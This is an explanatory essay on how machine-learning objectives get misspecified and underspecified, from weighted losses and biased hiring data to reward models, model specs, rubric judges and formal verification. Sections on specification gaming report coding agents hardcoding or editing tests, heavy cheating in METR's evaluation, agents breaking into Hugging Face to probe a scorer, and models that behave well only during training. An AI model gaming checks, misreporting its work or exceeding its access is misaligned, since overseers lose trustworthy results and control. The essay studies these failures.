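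The measurements are more convincing than this explanation, at least for rare diseases. Only 0.3% of the training X-rays showed pneumonia, so most of the useful distinctions are between low probabilities. Weighting can have the opposite effect there. Splitting a group with a 0.3% chance of pneumonia into groups with 0.1% and 0.5% reduces the ordinary loss by about 4% and the weighted loss by about 8%. Autor and colleagues themselves point out that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. Another possible cause is that weighted training depends too heavily on a few images. With a weight of 99, the 0.3% of X-rays that show pneumonia carry almost a quarter of the total weight, so their quirks strongly influence the model.

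The weighted loss was correctly specified, because it ranked predictions exactly as the doctors would. Whatever the cause, training on it gave worse results than training on a loss that left out their priorities.

### Choosing data: what the examples say and leave out

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers, so the examples define much of the goal. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants from one to five stars, trained on the résumés of people the company had hired. Amazon's engineers wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but the data only showed what previously successful applicants looked like. The model learned to give lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain", although nobody had written a formula that penalised women. It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool.

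Data can also cover the wrong situations. Wiener expected that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch weapons. They would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what a country wants, he wrote, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival.

Data may also omit something essential. In *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish *goal encoding*, the translation of human intentions into an objective, from *digitalization*, the translation of physical reality into data. They argue that better optimisation cannot fully make up for what digitalization loses. The breast-cancer data in the clustering study are a simple example, because no loss function can separate a survivor from a non-survivor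 if their records are identical. Xiao and colleagues propose a framework for tracing such failures but don't measure how common each kind is.

### Training: three ways to miss the best rule

Once a developer has settled the target, loss and data, training should find the rule with the lowest risk, or expected loss. It usually falls short, and machine-learning theorists divide the shortfall into three parts:

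excess risk = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

*Approximation error* arises because a model can represent only some rules, and the best possible rule may not be among them. *Estimation error* arises because the developer has a limited number of examples, and the rule that does best on those examples may not do best on new ones. *Optimisation error* arises because the training algorithm may stop before it finds the rule that does best on the examples.

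Suppose the best possible rule for reading X-rays would misclassify 10% of them, because some images are too unclear for anyone to interpret. The best rule that a certain network can represent misclassifies 12%, so the approximation error is 2 percentage points. The version of the network that does best on the training images misclassifies 15% of new images, so the estimation error is 3 points. The version that training actually finds misclassifies 16%, so the optimisation error is 1 point. A larger network may reduce the approximation error but often increases the estimation error, which more data would reduce. Longer training can reduce the optimisation error. This last error can also be negative, because a network that stops training early may misclassify only 14% of new images, rather than 15%, if further training would have fitted it to accidents in the training images.

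Wiener's checkers programs had an approximation error. They played well until few pieces remained, then were clumsy at finishing off their opponents. He explained that most of them used the same strategy throughout the game, although the endgame needs a different one. No choice of weights could fix this as long as the program had to use the same weights for the whole game.

Approximation error can't explain the difference between the two training methods for the pneumonia model. A standard network could produce the adjusted predictions by adding a constant to one of its outputs, so both methods had the same best rule available. Weighted training ended further from that rule because of estimation error, optimisation error or both.

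All three errors measure the distance from the best rule under the stated loss. If the developers of the hospital algorithm had reduced all three to zero, they would have had the best possible predictor of health costs, but it would still have underestimated the needs of Black patients.

### Use: when the data allow more than one rule

A model can also have a low loss on new cases and still be wrong, if those cases share the peculiarities of the training data. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia using X-rays from different hospital systems. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on new X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data. The networks could identify an image's hospital system almost perfectly. Pneumonia was much more common in some hospitals' data than in others', so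 a network could lower its loss by recognising the hospital as well as the disease.

An objective is *underspecified* when several different solutions satisfy it equally well but only some are wanted. If every X-ray from one hospital showed pneumonia and none from another did, a rule that recognised the disease and a rule that recognised the hospital would both have zero loss, and neither the loss nor the data would give a reason to prefer one. Underspecification differs from misspecification, in which the unwanted rule would score better than the wanted one.

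It also differs from estimation error because more data of the same kind won't remove it. A million more X-rays from the same two hospitals would leave the two rules tied, but a few hundred from a third hospital might separate them. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed that such ties are common. They trained models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The models did about equally well on ordinary tests, but their performance varied much more under unfamiliar conditions, such as on photographs of the retina from a type of camera not in the training data.

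Xiao and colleagues connect underspecification to both of their interfaces. Incomplete data allow more solutions, and the objective determines which of them training produces. An objective that leaves out stability, for example, does not penalize a rule that stops working when conditions change.

When the system is an agent, the same kind of tie can affect what it pursues. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with a video game called CoinRun, where the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters on the way, which showed that it had kept its skills but was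 pursuing a different goal.

The reward was correct throughout, because it was given only for reaching the coin. But on the training levels, "reach the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward, so the goal was underspecified, and training happened to produce "go to the right" instead of the intended goal.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) discusses a more worrying possibility, which Evan Hubinger and others first described in 2019. A trained model might itself search for actions that achieve some objective, and that objective might differ from the one used in training. Such a model could behave well during training only because this helped it achieve its own objective. Goal misgeneralisation can also occur without such a search. The CoinRun agent, for example, may only have had a strong tendency to move right.

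### When does a shortcut count as specification gaming?

*Specification gaming*, or reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. One of Rudner and Toner's examples is a boat in a racing game that never finished the race. It earned the most points by circling in a harbour, where it repeatedly caught fire. Another is a dolphin in Mississippi whose trainers gave it fish for bringing them litter. It hid the litter in a corner of its pool and tore off small pieces, each of which earned another fish.

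The definition is harder to apply to coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. Developers often score them with automatic tests, which run the finished program and compare its output with the right answers. Suppose someone asks an agent for a program that sorts names alphabetically, and scores it with three tests:

- The agent writes a program that recognises the three test lists and returns the expected answers, but cannot sort any other list. This is clearly specification gaming.
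- It writes a program that sorts most lists correctly but puts names with accents in the wrong place. None of the tests includes an accent, so the program gets full marks. This is better described as underspecification, because the tests can't distinguish the program from a correct one and most of the purpose survives.
- It calls a sorting command that is already part of the programming language. For a company that needs sorted names, this is the best solution. For a teacher who wants an example of how sorting works, it defeats the purpose.

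In the last case, the program and its score are the same for both people. Whether it counts as gaming depends on why each person asked for it, which the tests don't record. Applying the definition therefore requires someone to compare a formal objective with an informal goal and judge whether the goal has been defeated.

Some agents have also edited the tests. If the instructions forbid this, the agent has passed the tests but broken the instructions, and both are explicit specifications. This is still gaming if the test score is the objective, but it is also disobedience, and recognizing that doesn't require guessing at an unstated purpose.

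Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini used this kind of conflict in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) to measure cheating without judging each case. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, for example by altering one expected answer. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass involves a shortcut. On one set of these tasks, made from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. GPT-5 and other models used methods ranging from editing the tests to changing how the program compares two values.

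The design makes cheating easy to count, but it only covers tasks that no honest solution can pass. An agent that cheats on three quarters of impossible tasks may cheat much less on tasks it can solve. An agent may also pass some tasks because it treated the tests as a more reliable description of what the developer wanted, as a human programmer might when a test and a document disagree.

### A measurement that depended on how testers counted cheating

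On ordinary tasks, evaluators have to decide how to treat each shortcut, and the decision can change the result enormously. METR (2026), an independent tester of AI systems, found this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

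METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The trade publication Research & Development World gives the results under three ways of counting.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
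| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement of what the model can do. A hypothetical example shows how they can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluators leave those attempts out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so these tasks are too long for the model under the first rule but within its reach under the other two. Transformer reports that leaving out attempts also removed some of METR's most informative tasks, which helps to explain the very wide interval.

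The best rule for scoring cheating depends on what the score is for. A company that wants to know how often it can use the model's work should count cheating as failure, because it can't use a program that only appears to work. But that rule underestimates what the model could do if it tried to solve every task honestly, since it might have solved some of the tasks on which it cheated. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets past the scoring, which is also useful to know but is not the programming ability that METR set out to measure.

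Gaming can also reach beyond the test itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Is the objective or the learning at fault?

For k-means, comparing the objective's value for the intended grouping with its value for the actual one showed whether the search or the objective had failed. A similar comparison often works for trained models. The objective is at fault if the actual behaviour scores better on the stated objective than the intended behaviour would, and the learning is at fault if it scores worse.

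| Case | Score of the actual behaviour, compared with the intended one | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Boat that circles in the harbour | Better | Objective |
| Hospital algorithm that ranks patients by cost | Better, since a ranking by need would predict costs less accurately | Objective |
| Pneumonia model after weighted training | Worse than the same network could achieve | Learning |
| CoinRun agent that runs past the coin | The same on training levels, worse on new ones | Disputed |

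The dispute about CoinRun is partly over what counts as the specification. Kenton and colleagues define it broadly, to include the reward, the environment and the training algorithm that the designer of a learning agent chooses. On that view, putting the coin in the same place on every level was a mistake in the specification. Someone who counts only the reward will say that the reward was right and the agent learned the wrong thing. Both sides agree on what happened and on the remedy, which is to move the coin around during training.

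The broad definition has the advantage of including everything the designer could have changed. But it makes nearly every failure a failure of specification, since the designer also chose the size of the network and the length of training. The narrow definition keeps specification failures distinct from other failures, but it can be used to excuse a designer who chose obviously inadequate data.

Researchers also divide the problem in different places. Kenton and colleagues describe one approach that first defines an objective and then optimises it, and another that first builds a system that is trying to do what people want and then makes it competent. Under the second approach, the question would be whether the boat was *trying* to win the race, and Kenton and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to define this mathematically. Researchers sometimes use the same terms differently, too.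 In Hubinger's terms, "outer" alignment concerns whether the training objective matches what people want, and "inner" alignment whether the model has learned that objective. Autor and colleagues call their own division analogous, but they use "outer" for learning the probability of a disease from an X-ray and "inner" for turning that probability into a prediction. The pneumonia model's main failure is therefore an outer one in their terms, although its training objective matched the doctors' priorities.

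Comparing scores is hardest for coding agents, because it requires knowing what training rewarded, and companies rarely publish this in full. If an agent passed faulty tests during training by taking shortcuts, those shortcuts earned a high reward and the objective was at fault. If training never rewarded shortcuts, the agent must have carried over a habit from somewhere else, such as a general tendency to make tests pass by any available means. An outsider who sees only the finished model would observe the same cheating in both cases, but the remedies differ. Repairing the faulty tests would remove the cause in the first case. In the second, the developer would need new training tasks on which making the tests pass and doing what the user asked lead to different behaviour.

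## Objectives learned from people or written in words

Training tasks that separate two behaviours help only if someone can tell which behaviour is right. People often find this easier than writing a formula. Maya couldn't score every possible state of her flat, but if Tom sent her two photographs, she could usually pick the tidier one. Developers collect many such judgements and train a model on them to assign the scores.

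### Learning a reward from comparisons

The usual method relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option has a score *r*, and the difference between two scores determines how often people will choose one option over the other:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

If the scores are equal, the predicted probability that people will choose A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

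A neural network reads each option and produces its score. The loss for one comparison is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the formula gave to the option the person chose. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons. If 73 out of 100 people chose A, the average loss for those choices is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. The trained network is a reward model, and developers can then train another system to maximise its scores.

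Learning an objective from people's judgments can take surprisingly little data. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons between short video clips, without having to define a backflip.

The formula measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care. If all 100 people choose A because its spelling is slightly better, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so training pushes the scores far apart. If 73 people strongly prefer A and 27 just as strongly prefer B, the gap settles at about 1. A trivial point that everyone agrees on can therefore count for more than a serious one that divides people.

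A reward model can go wrong by predicting people's judgements badly, or by accurately predicting judgements that don't match what people want. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton isolated the prediction problem in 2022 by using a large reward model in place of the human judge and treating its scores as the truth. They trained other reward models on its judgements, then optimised against those models. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, even as the other models' scores kept rising.

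More comparisons can reduce such prediction errors, but they don't help when the judgements themselves are mistaken. Christiano's team also trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. It learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. More judgements from the same camera would have trained the reward model to reproduce this mistake more accurately, but a second camera could have exposed it.

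In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, Yan and Cheng (2026) survey how developers tune image generators to human preferences. They point out that choices, clicks and ratings each capture only part of what a user wants. Users also tend to work out their goals by generating an image, looking at it and revising the request. Automated measures of success often rest on the same assumptions as the objective, so scores on both can improve without users liking the images any better.

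### Treating a stated reward as evidence

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a reward inferred from people's choices as a proxy for a true reward that the agent doesn't know. An agent could also treat a reward that someone wrote by hand as a proxy, and *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to do this. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works on her test maps, which contain only dirt, grass and the target. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered, and may drive straight into it if it takes her reward literally.

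Their method assumes that a designer is likely to pick a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here *V* is the true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces on the training maps, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot starts with a range of possible true rewards and uses this formula to update their probabilities.

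Suppose one candidate objective treats lava as harmless and another treats it as disastrous. Both recommend the same routes on Alice's maps, which have no lava, so her reward would have suited her equally well under either and provides no evidence about lava. Her reward does provide evidence about grass, because it would have produced bad routes on those maps if she had wanted the robot to seek out grass.

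The robot also has to plan with this uncertainty. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, the direct route takes 5 steps and crosses lava, and a detour takes 9 steps. The robot assigns a 10% probability to an additional penalty of 20 for crossing lava. The direct route then has an average penalty of 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 7, so a robot that minimises the average penalty still crosses the lava. In the worst case, the direct route has a penalty of 25 and the detour only 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible rewards. They acknowledge that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

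In their simulations, lava covered 5% of the test maps, and robots using the method entered it less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the robots had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw numbers for each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. Robots using the method did worse because they had to reconstruct, from the raw numbers, a reward that Alice had defined on the classifier's labels, while also working out how uncertain that reward was. The researchers chose the stated rewards themselves instead of testing real designers, so the results don't show whether people's mistakes follow the formula.

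Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the method with how people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because the speaker could have said "all". Tom interprets Maya's request similarly. She was thinking of an ordinary fortnight when she asked him to "keep the flat tidy", so he wouldn't take it as guidance on what to do about a burst pipe.

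*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and treats these rewards as independent evidence about one true reward. She doesn't have to find a single reward that works in every environment. But if she never thinks of a hazard such as lava, she will leave it out of every reward, however many she writes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the system ask the designer questions, which may remind her of something she had forgotten.

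### Asking which points belong together

*Clustering with Same-Cluster Queries* (Ashtiani, Kushagra and Ben-David, 2016) lets a clustering algorithm ask a user whether two points belong in the same group. The user needs to understand the intended grouping only well enough to answer, and never has to state an objective.

In the earlier example, 10 points at position 0 represented patients with a rare disease, and 500 points each at positions 4 and 6 represented everyone else. Splitting the large group gave a lower k-means cost than keeping it together. Suppose the algorithm picks a random point, say one at 4, and sorts the others by their distance from it. The rest of the points at 4 come first, then those at 6, then the 10 patients. The doctor then says whether the point halfway down the list belongs with the first one. If it does, the boundary between the groups must be further down, and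 the next question is about the middle of the remaining part. Each answer halves the part of the list that could contain the boundary, so about ten questions are enough to find the grouping the doctor wanted.

The full algorithm takes a larger random sample, estimates the centre of one group, finds the group's edge by the same halving method, and repeats this for the remaining groups. For n points in k groups, the number of questions grows roughly as k² log k + k log n, so doubling the number of points adds about one question per group.

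The wanted grouping must have a *margin*, meaning that for some number γ above 1, every point outside a group is more than γ times as far from the group's centre as any point inside it. The doctor's grouping easily meets this condition, but the alternative wanted by an analyst who considers the 10 points faulty readings does not. The group containing those readings would have its centre at 3.92, which is 3.92 from the readings but only 2.08 from the points in the other group.

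Ashtiani and colleagues also prove that asking a user questions can greatly reduce the computation needed. If the number of groups grows with the dataset, finding the optimal k-means grouping is NP-hard even when that grouping has a margin of about 1.84. If a user answers questions according to the optimal grouping, their algorithm finds it quickly with high probability. *Approximate Clustering with Same-Cluster Queries* (2017) drops the margin condition and gets the k-means objective as close to its minimum as desired, using a number of questions that doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

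Those two results help with the search but not with specifying the objective. They require answers that match the optimal k-means grouping, but a doctor would answer according to who has the disease. *Learning to Cluster via Same-Cluster Queries* (2021) is closer to her situation, because it allows groups of any shape and answers that are wrong with a fixed probability below one half. But it still assumes that each question has a right answer, so it doesn't cover a user who hasn't decided whether two customers are of the same type.

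### Grouping by a criterion in words

Users can now also state the criterion directly. For example, biologists could sort the crabs by species or by sex, and one word would specify which grouping they want. Ordinary k-means cannot use that word, but a language model can change how it represents the data in response to it.

*Out-of-the-Box Conditional Text Embeddings from Large Language Models* (2025) uses written prompts to control how Amazon reviews are grouped. The reviews have separate labels for product category and star rating. A prompt names the aspect of interest, a language model turns each review into a list of numbers that reflects that aspect, and k-means groups the lists. Changing the prompt changes which reviews are close together without changing the k-means formula.

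*In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a model to group images directly, according to a condition in the prompt. The tests used 10 to 30 images from two classes, and the version with the most detailed image input was about 73% to more than 99% accurate, depending on the dataset and the condition. The trained models beat every alternative on two of the image collections.

*Cequel* (2025) points out that asking a language model about every pair is too expensive for larger collections of text. A collection of 10,000 texts has almost 50 million pairs. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) divides the work among several language-model agents and accepts a free-text description of the grouping a user wants. Its average adjusted Rand index on seven public datasets was 47% higher than that of the best earlier method. As with k-means, agreement with the supplied labels only partly tests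 whether users get the groupings they ask for.

### What non-experts write when they specify a task

Someone may still have to write an objective, and researchers commonly assume that ordinary people would rather describe a goal than design a reward function. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested in *Goals vs. Rewards* whether people are also better at describing goals.

The researchers recruited 30 people, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. Fifteen watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger, and then had to specify each behaviour both as a goal and as a reward function. For the goal, they chose the facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is in the office". For the reward function, they filled in a table of points for taking an action while some fact was true. The researchers then computed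 the best behaviour under each table and checked whether it matched the video.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the reward functions. The most common mistake was to include something true only in the middle of the video. For example, participants wrote that the robot should be holding the suitcase, although it had put the suitcase down by the end. They were describing how the task went, which fits in a table of rewards but not in a list of final facts.

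Two follow-up studies narrowed the gap. In one, the videos showed when a fact stopped being true. In the other, participants gave points for facts without linking them to actions.

| Study | Specifications of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos show facts becoming false | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Points for facts, without actions | 15 | 67% | 67% |

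Participants nevertheless preferred goals. In the main study, 87% found them easier to specify than reward functions, which took about 80% longer. A separate group of 15 people tried to pick which of three videos matched a given specification, and they were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards.

The scoring in the main study slightly favoured rewards. An incomplete list of goals counted as wrong, but a reward function counted as correct even if the behaviour in the video only tied for best. By this definition, a table of zeros would be correct, because it makes every behaviour equally good. Four of the 21 correct reward functions involved such ties. Without them, the share of correct reward functions falls to 38%, still twice the share for goals.

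Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Each task had only six or seven facts, and nothing happened by chance. The participants were also given a finished behaviour, so the study tests whether people can translate a known behaviour into a specification, not whether they can foresee what they want in situations they haven't seen, which was Alice's difficulty with the lava.

### Rules and reasons for language models

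Developers of language models now publish long documents in ordinary language about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the company's aims can conflict, and relies on a *chain of command*, which ranks instructions by who gave them. The document contains some rules that neither developers nor users can override, and others that are defaults, which apply when nobody has stated a preference. A user can override the default against abuse, for example, by asking the model to insult him in fun.

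According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the chain of command also covers requests that leave out details. A model working on its own should fill in the gaps while avoiding irreversible actions and unpleasant surprises. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people, so they can tell mistakes from intended behaviour and argue about what should be intended.

Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mainly for its Claude models. The document is the final authority on the values and behaviour the company wants from them, and Anthropic wants all other training to be consistent with both its letter and its spirit. It includes some absolute prohibitions but relies more on explaining reasons. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to exercise judgement in unfamiliar situations, models need to understand why people want certain behaviour.

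Writing an objective in ordinary language lets a company avoid deciding every trade-off in advance. For example, "Balance honesty with compassion" doesn't specify how much dishonesty a given amount of comfort is worth, and a person can follow it without working that out.

### How a judge turns a text into a function

Training needs something more definite than a written text, because it has to favour some responses over others. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to produce training data and to rank responses. Once a model scores or ranks responses against a text, the text and the model together form an objective function, and any trade-off the text leaves open depends on the model.

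The same rubric can rank two answers differently depending on how a judge interprets its wording. Suppose a user reports sudden chest pain, and a rubric gives 5 points for advising an emergency call, 4 for plain language and 3 for explaining possible causes. Answer A advises the call but explains nothing. Answer B explains the causes in plain language but doesn't mention calling anyone, so it gets 7 points. If the judge considers A's language plain, A gets 9 points. If the judge objects to one medical term, A gets only 5, and B scores higher even though its omission could be fatal.

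*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters by training the same small language model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges. The trained models' scores varied substantially. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge. The best results came from a method that gives more weight to more confident judges and leaves an answer out of training when the judges disagree strongly about it.

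Training on rubrics can still be useful. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with training on a judge's single overall rating of each answer. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The science result is more convincing because GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice and needs no judge. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so a model could do well there by learning what such judges reward.

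*Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller test of rubric training. The number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The average answer became a third shorter, so the improvement didn't come from writing longer answers. A check with another judge also suggested an improvement but was inconclusive.

### Testing the written specifications

If a document's principles conflict, a model can't satisfy all of them, however well it has learned them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts by pairing values from a list of 3,307 and having language models write requests in which the two values clash. In one request, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that cloud computing will cut costs by 50%.

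They gave more than 300,000 such requests to 12 models from four companies and scored each response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification, using three language models as judges. In the table, a model fails if most judges rate its response as a violation or as not clearly compliant.

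| Requests | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that when five models respond very differently and all fail, the specification is probably at fault. When the researchers read such cases, they found principles that contradict each other, though a shared flaw from the models' training might also explain the failures. They also found requests where very different responses all passed, so the specification didn't help in choosing the best one.

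The judges agreed only about 70% of the time, often because they interpreted the same wording differently. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7% by majority vote and on 49.4% when an objection from any one judge was enough. These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because even the random sample came from requests designed to force a conflict.

OpenAI has since released a set of tests for the *Model Spec* and reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones. It says only a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by more recent rules. It also accepts that its models don't fully follow the document. Training can lag behind a new version of the *Model Spec*, teach the wrong thing by accident or miss rare situations, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

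Most people give these models a sentence or two rather than a specification. Chenyang Yang and colleagues reported in 2025 that models met requirements missing from the prompt about 41% of the time, but that incomplete prompts were twice as likely to give worse results after a change to the model or the wording. In another 2025 study, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave coding agents deliberately vague versions of software tasks. The agents did better when they could question a simulated user, but they had trouble recognising which requests were vague.

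### From words to rules that a computer can check

Another approach uses a language model to turn a request into formal rules, so that a computer can check them by logic and no judge has to score the result. Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026), in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, applied this to driving:

1. An expert states a goal, such as responding correctly to a sudden obstacle.
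2. A language model lists conditions that would achieve the goal, such as emergency braking, and merges those that overlap.
3. The model translates each condition into a logical formula.
4. The model judges which conditions are necessary and which combinations are enough.
5. Software checks that the formulas are well formed, don't contradict the existing rules and preserve the required safety properties.

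The prototype produced usable rules in two driving scenarios. The automated checks can show that a new rule is consistent with the others, but not that the list of conditions captures what it means to respond correctly. The language model made that judgement using the ordinary-language versions, because models reason better with those than with formulas.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a more ambitious use of formal rules in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. An AI system would come with a *safety specification*, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a *world model*, which describes how the system's actions affect the world. A *verifier* would then prove that the system meets the specification, or put an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. Engineers already do this for some drones and robots, for example by proving that a controller keeps a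 machine within a safe region.

A proof that a program meets its specification is only as good as the specification. If the specification requires only that a program return names in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the names in the input, and even then it leaves open where accented letters belong. Each addition rules out an unwanted program, but no proof can show that the list of requirements is complete, because a proof covers only the requirements that someone has written down.

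The guarantee also depends on the world model. If that model has a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the guarantee over *n* steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is about 37%.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a word like "harm" is hard to formalise. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on facts about that person's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. The specification could avoid depending on those facts by forbidding only advice the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to determine what a model believes. Learning the specification from people's behaviour doesn't fully solve the problem either, because most kinds of data are consistent with several reward functions, no matter how much data is collected.

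Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide, from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (everything people might want in every context). Text that an opaque AI system interprets is at level 2, and hand-written rules for a few tractable properties are at level 3. Level 3 is probably the more useful comparison for present engineering. A proof that a delivery drone stays out of an airport's airspace is valuable even if it doesn't cover noise or privacy. They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, to relieve the pressure to optimise. Once the drone is outside the airspace, it gains nothing by flying further away.

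### Does a model that understands people close the gap?

Many people expect capable language models to make precise objectives unnecessary, because the models will be able to infer what people mean. This will work only if the models infer people's intentions correctly, training makes them act on those intentions, and the intentions are definite enough to act on.

There is good evidence that models understand a lot. They can group reviews by topic or by rating when someone names the criterion, and they would know that Maya's letters don't belong in the bin. OpenAI used to tell its models to show their work before answering hard calculations, and reports that newer ones learn to do this without being told. Failures are often due to missing information. However intelligent a model was, it couldn't work out that Maya is saving her old newspapers and, like Tom, would have to ask. Agents' trouble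 recognising vague requests is therefore a serious weakness, though training can probably reduce it.

It is more doubtful whether models act on what they understand. In *ImpossibleBench*, models passed tests that contradicted explicit written instructions, sometimes by editing the tests, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. Better understanding could make this worse. If a model can predict both what a user wants and what a judge will reward, it can find the cases where the two differ, and training then reinforces what the judge rewards. However, OpenAI's reported improvements and the multiple-choice results for rubrics suggest that training on written criteria often does produce the intended behaviour.

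Better models can't supply an intention that doesn't exist, such as how many stray cups Maya would consider as bad as an unmade bed. OpenAI makes a similar point about values, arguing that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make. The disagreements between models in the stress tests are weaker evidence that intentions are missing than they seem, because the companies may have trained their models towards different but definite aims.

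If Maya has no settled view about the notes on her study floor, a model that understood her perfectly would conclude that she has none. It could ask her, or photograph the notes and stack them so she could put them back. A reward model or a judge would still give these two responses different scores, and the difference would come from whoever built the judge or wrote the rubric. Liu and colleagues avoid some of these forced rankings by dropping answers on which their judges disagree, but the trained model must still choose how to handle the notes.
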